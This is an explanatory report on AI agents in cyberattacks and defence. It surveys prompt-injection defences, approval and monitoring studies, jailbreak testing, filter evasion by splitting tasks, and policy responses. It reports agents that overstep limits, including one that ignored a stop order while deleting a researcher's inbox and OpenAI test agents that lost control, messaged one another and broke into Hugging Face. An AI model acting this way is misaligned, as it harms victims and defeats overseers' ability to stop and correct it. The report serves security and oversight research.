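Progent is a program that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. Its developers reported that adapted attacks succeeded in roughly 0.5 to 4.2% of cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Ma and colleagues achieved a success rate of 7.7% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence, and found that Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Progent cannot prevent an attacker from misusing an action that the task requires.

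### Separating reading from acting

A stronger design never shows untrusted text to the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, the best-known example, uses two models. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the first model receives only this request and writes a plan to open the file, find the payee and amount, and pay. The second model reads the file but cannot use any tools. It returns the payee and amount to an ordinary program, which makes the payment without showing them to the first model.

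Text in the file therefore cannot add a step to the plan. It could still supply a false payee, so the program also tracks where each value came from and checks whether the owner's rules allow the intended use. This protection fails if the rules are wrong.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains why such designs make agents less useful. The first model has to plan before either model has read the untrusted text, so the plan cannot account for what the text says. For example, the model cannot plan how to complete a to-do list that it is not allowed to see. Developers can let the second model pass back a restricted summary, but it is hard to include enough information in it.

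Some designs reduce task completion more than others. DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, whereas ROPE, which also tracks where values come from, lowered completion by at most seven percentage points. Both kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task, including those where the filters did worst.

### Control over what enters memory

Zha and Wang found that ordinary access controls did not stop injections from persisting in memory, because the agent is allowed to read and write its own memory. In their view, the danger comes when the model rereads the injected text while it can still act on it.

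The defence labels files that outside text may have influenced, locks the instruction files that an agent loads automatically, and keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. For example, an agent could save an invoice's due date in a date field, but not a paragraph about what the supplier wants. However, much of the information that makes memory useful is free-form, such as a client's reasons for rejecting a design.

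### Human approval of irreversible steps

A person can stop a harmful action that every other defence has missed, but only if they notice it. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so this does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also slipped a dangerous command into the requests shown to 1,053 paid testers, who caught it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests.

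More informative requests from agents help people judge them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 960 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless, but the agent had copied raw invoice data into that file several steps earlier.

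With an ordinary approval request, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions. When they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. With a display that connected the relevant steps, they approved 24.2%, though the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Volunteers took about twice as long to decide with the display as with an ordinary request.

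Letting people set rules in advance did not stop an agent from overreaching. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action blocked these seven at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who judged every action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually approved the action when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under these rules.

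Some users stop reviewing their agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted with automatic approval.

A second model can check actions instead. Anthropic's automatic checker caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, by the company's earlier figures, it missed 17% of real actions that went too far. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 ambiguous situations in which it missed 81%. The tests are not directly comparable because ambiguous cases are harder to judge, but a checker's score on obvious dangers is a poor guide to how it handles subtle ones.

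These results support asking people for approval rarely, and only for steps that nobody can undo, such as making a payment or deleting the last backup. Someone who gets three requests a day has time to read them. The owner still has to identify those steps correctly, including ones that look routine, such as sending a file to an auditor.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its keys

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and ignored an order to stop. A reliable stop therefore has to come from outside the model, by ending the program and cancelling its keys, because an attacker who has copied the keys can continue without the agent. The owner also has to find any sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and check the agent's memory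 before restarting it.

Delay can let an attack do more damage. OpenAI's staff took five hours to begin stopping their tests in July. In that time, a thief working at the pace of Google's six-hour campaign could collect about 1,600 more credentials. The first transfers at Binance were too fast for almost any manual response, but the theft continued for nearly four hours.

An organisation can find out how long containment would take by running a drill and timing it from the alarm until the last key stops working. A drill can also reveal steps in the wrong order, such as cancelling credentials before removing malware like the Tensorlake worm.

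### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The main argument that AI agents favour defenders is that developers can use them to find flaws before releasing a program. The agents can have full access to the code, and the flaws can be removed before attackers see them. Customers then don't need an update to fix those flaws, so even small organisations without technical staff benefit. AI already finds serious flaws in widely used software. Weeks after the PHP alert, the startup Calif said it had used AI to help find a bug in the programming language Java, and Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix.

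But both of those flaws were in software that people were already using, so users had to install each fix before attackers exploited the flaw. This is the first reason to think that AI favours attackers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding flaws in them. A small firm may have nobody to install updates, and the maker of an old router may no longer provide any.

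In the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, 625 were still exposed when an exploit appeared after four weeks. If the exploit appeared after one day, half of the remaining organisations would have to update every six hours, instead of every week, to keep the number exposed at 625.

Google's figures fit both arguments. Monthly disclosures doubled, which defenders can count as progress, but attackers also exploited more flaws. Google found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Finding those flaws first helps if owners install the fixes, but otherwise it gives attackers a better list of targets. The most useful missing figure is the share of machines that still lack a fix when the first exploit appears.

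For now, attackers have probably gained more against organisations that update slowly than against those with well-maintained systems. Britain's NCSC considered nearly all the attacks it had seen preventable, and standard defences stopped most exploits in ExploitGym. Searching for flaws before release could eventually shift the balance towards defenders, but it doesn't protect equipment already in use, so attackers will keep much of their advantage until owners update or replace it.

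## What AI developers and governments do

The owner of a network can defend only that network, but the company that makes a model can try to keep attackers from using the model at all, as long as it runs on the company's own servers. Governments can require companies to test their models, report incidents or limit who gets access to them.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the model from responding. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now blocks individual requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models.

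Filters work well against people who ask openly. OpenAI's filters kept GPT-5.5 from producing a single exploit in ExploitGym. But an attacker can split an operation into tasks that each look harmless, as GTG-1002 did, and a filter that checks one request at a time may miss the operation as a whole.

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber work. The company expects someone to find one eventually, so it keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards.

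Strict filters also block legitimate requests, and because attackers are rare, these can outnumber the malicious requests blocked. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 from attackers and 9,999 from everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad.

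### Bans and shared intelligence

When a company detects misuse, it can ban the account and share what it has learned. In its September report, Anthropic says it disrupted every operation it describes and found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable was on general release for only about two of the nine months covered, few organisations had Mythos, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

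AI developers often ban attackers after the damage is done. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The activist used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers for the whole campaign, and cancelling a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner.

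Anthropic also banned GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group had targeted roughly 50 organisations and used Claude to search network equipment for flaws. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which the group keeps despite the ban.

Criminals also sell access to stolen accounts. One group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model, and it stole its customers' credentials to sell to other resellers. Some banned attackers have probably switched to resellers or open models, and Anthropic does not report how many came back.

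Sharing intelligence helps because a developer and a victim hold different evidence about an attack. Anthropic and Microsoft worked together on GTG-20006 and produced a fuller account than either could have alone. There are no public figures on how many attacks such exchanges prevent.

### Verified access for defenders

Security professionals need many of the abilities that filters block. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved users work without some of the safeguards, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

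PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack in July, safeguards on US models blocked it. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises organisations to apply for such access and practise with it before they need it.

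Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model failed, but a less determined group had already gained access to a restricted Claude model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

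The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published what happened to the results:

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
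|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked first. Only 14% of the reported flaws had fixes, although most were still within the 90 days that developers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model.

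The restriction therefore gave defenders time, but many could not use all of it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, defenders' head start over attackers who use open models had largely run out by the autumn.

The restriction also failed to keep out unauthorized users. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small group from a private online forum that gained access on the day of the announcement. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. A criminal or spy with the same access could have used it to carry out cyberattacks.

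Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Each addition helps another defender but also gives attackers another place to steal access from. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards, for general use. Those safeguards are important because Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

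### The argument over open-weight models

None of these controls works on an open-weight model that someone else is running. Its maker cannot recall it after discovering a danger, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that one company, citing download figures, argues that Hugging Face is a major distribution point for models with no safety layer. Hugging Face could remove such models from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

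Hugging Face also benefited from open models as a defender. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, and a Chinese open model helped with the defence. During an attack, defenders using an open model do not have to persuade an AI company that their requests are legitimate.

Researchers also need open models because outsiders cannot study the internal activity of a model that they can use only through its maker's website. Ye and colleagues studied a model's internal activity to find out why injected commands work.

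Countries without a leading AI company also have reason to want models that nobody abroad can switch off. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models for everyone. A ministry in Nairobi that relied on Fable to check its software would have lost access that evening, but it could have kept using an open model on its own computers.

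Verified access could meet some of these needs, but only for organisations that a company and its government will approve. Another compromise would be to delay the release of the most capable open models. Defenders might lose little by waiting, because much of their work, such as sorting through attack records, does not require the ability to find zero-days. Attackers would also have to wait for these models, which would give system owners time to fix flaws that closed models had found.

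However, a delay is difficult to enforce. Many of the leading open models come from China, so American limits would do little to keep these models from attackers and could leave defenders more dependent on Chinese developers. A delay also helps only if system owners use the time to install fixes. The case for a delay is therefore strongest when a model is much better at cyberattacks than those already available, because restricting a model that offers attackers little new would mostly hurt its honest users.

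### Government testing and the Fable suspension

Public institutes in Britain and the US test leading models before release. Their staff can compare models from different companies and do not profit from a good result. But the Fable case shows that testing does little to settle whether a model is safe enough unless the government and the company agree on the standard.

The US order came three days after Fable's release, even though the government had helped to test its safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method revealed only a few minor flaws that were already public and that other models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models for this reason would halt almost every new release. This account comes from Anthropic,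 which was defending its product, and the government did not publish its evidence.

The suspension lasted 18 days. It ended after Anthropic added a filter against one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged, and after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

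In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. These controls let the government act within hours, but they restrict people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc system in which the government's role before a model's release was still unsettled.

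### Guidance and reporting duties

Security agencies have also published advice, such as the Swiss NCSC's 24-hour limit for critical updates and the May guidance on agents from CISA and its foreign partners. Organisations can ignore such advice, and those with the fewest staff are least able to follow it.

Binding reporting duties in Switzerland and Japan fall on victims, who may not know whether an agent attacked them. Newer AI laws also place binding duties on developers, who can check their own records.

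The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. It lists AI-enabled cyberattacks as one of four risks that developers must always assess. It also gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

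California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight counts as such a risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

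The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, did not cause damage on that scale, and served mainly as a warning. A law written for catastrophes can easily miss such an intrusion. The Californian law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, so OpenAI might still have had to report the incident, though this is debatable.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

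On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two claims, both based on broader state law.

The first allegation is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

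The second claim is public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted documents.

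California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and repay money that people and organisations lost. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change its practices may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

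OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed findings, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying and disclosing similar behaviour. It also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

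No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI admits in its report that it should have responded sooner to the warning signs, which supports part of the case. Similar problems at other labs do not answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored these warnings. But California has to prove that the company broke the law, and a poor response to a warning is not necessarily deception.

Since July, OpenAI has begun monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what had happened, so it may work less well on a new kind of incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging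 Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

Other states have also questioned OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model that then broke into several networks, but most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that applied only when a model went on sale would therefore not have prevented the attack.

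### Proposals still in dispute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require leading developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators inside their labs, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

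For cyberattacks, the main change would be that developers were no longer the only ones judging their models. Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI might have asked in May why agents were leaving one another messages. They might also have misjudged the problem, as some OpenAI staff did, so they would need the power to stop tests as well as observe them. The waiting period could give system owners more time to install fixes, but it would not delay attacks that use models already available.

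David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The concern has a real basis, because a large company can afford extensive testing more easily than a small rival. A requirement to prove that safeguards will last could also exclude open-weight models entirely, which would help companies that sell closed ones, including Anthropic.

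But Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic too. In its June statement, the company supported letting the government block unsafe releases if the process was transparent and based on technical facts, while objecting to the order against Fable. Anthropic's interest is a good reason for lawmakers to examine who would pay for the tests and who would set the standard, but it does not show that outside testing would fail to catch dangerous models.

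In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Investing in resilience to cyberattacks could mean paying people to maintain open-source software, replacing equipment that no longer receives updates, and helping hospitals and small firms practise restoring their systems. These measures would help whether an attacker used a closed model, a stolen account or an open model that nobody can withdraw.

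Project Glasswing's early results support this priority, because a model found flaws faster than people could fix them. But Kapoor and colleagues also expect organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, and a hospital may need years to replace equipment that an agent can attack today. Controls on the strongest models could give the hospital some of that time, but it would still need money and staff for the replacement.
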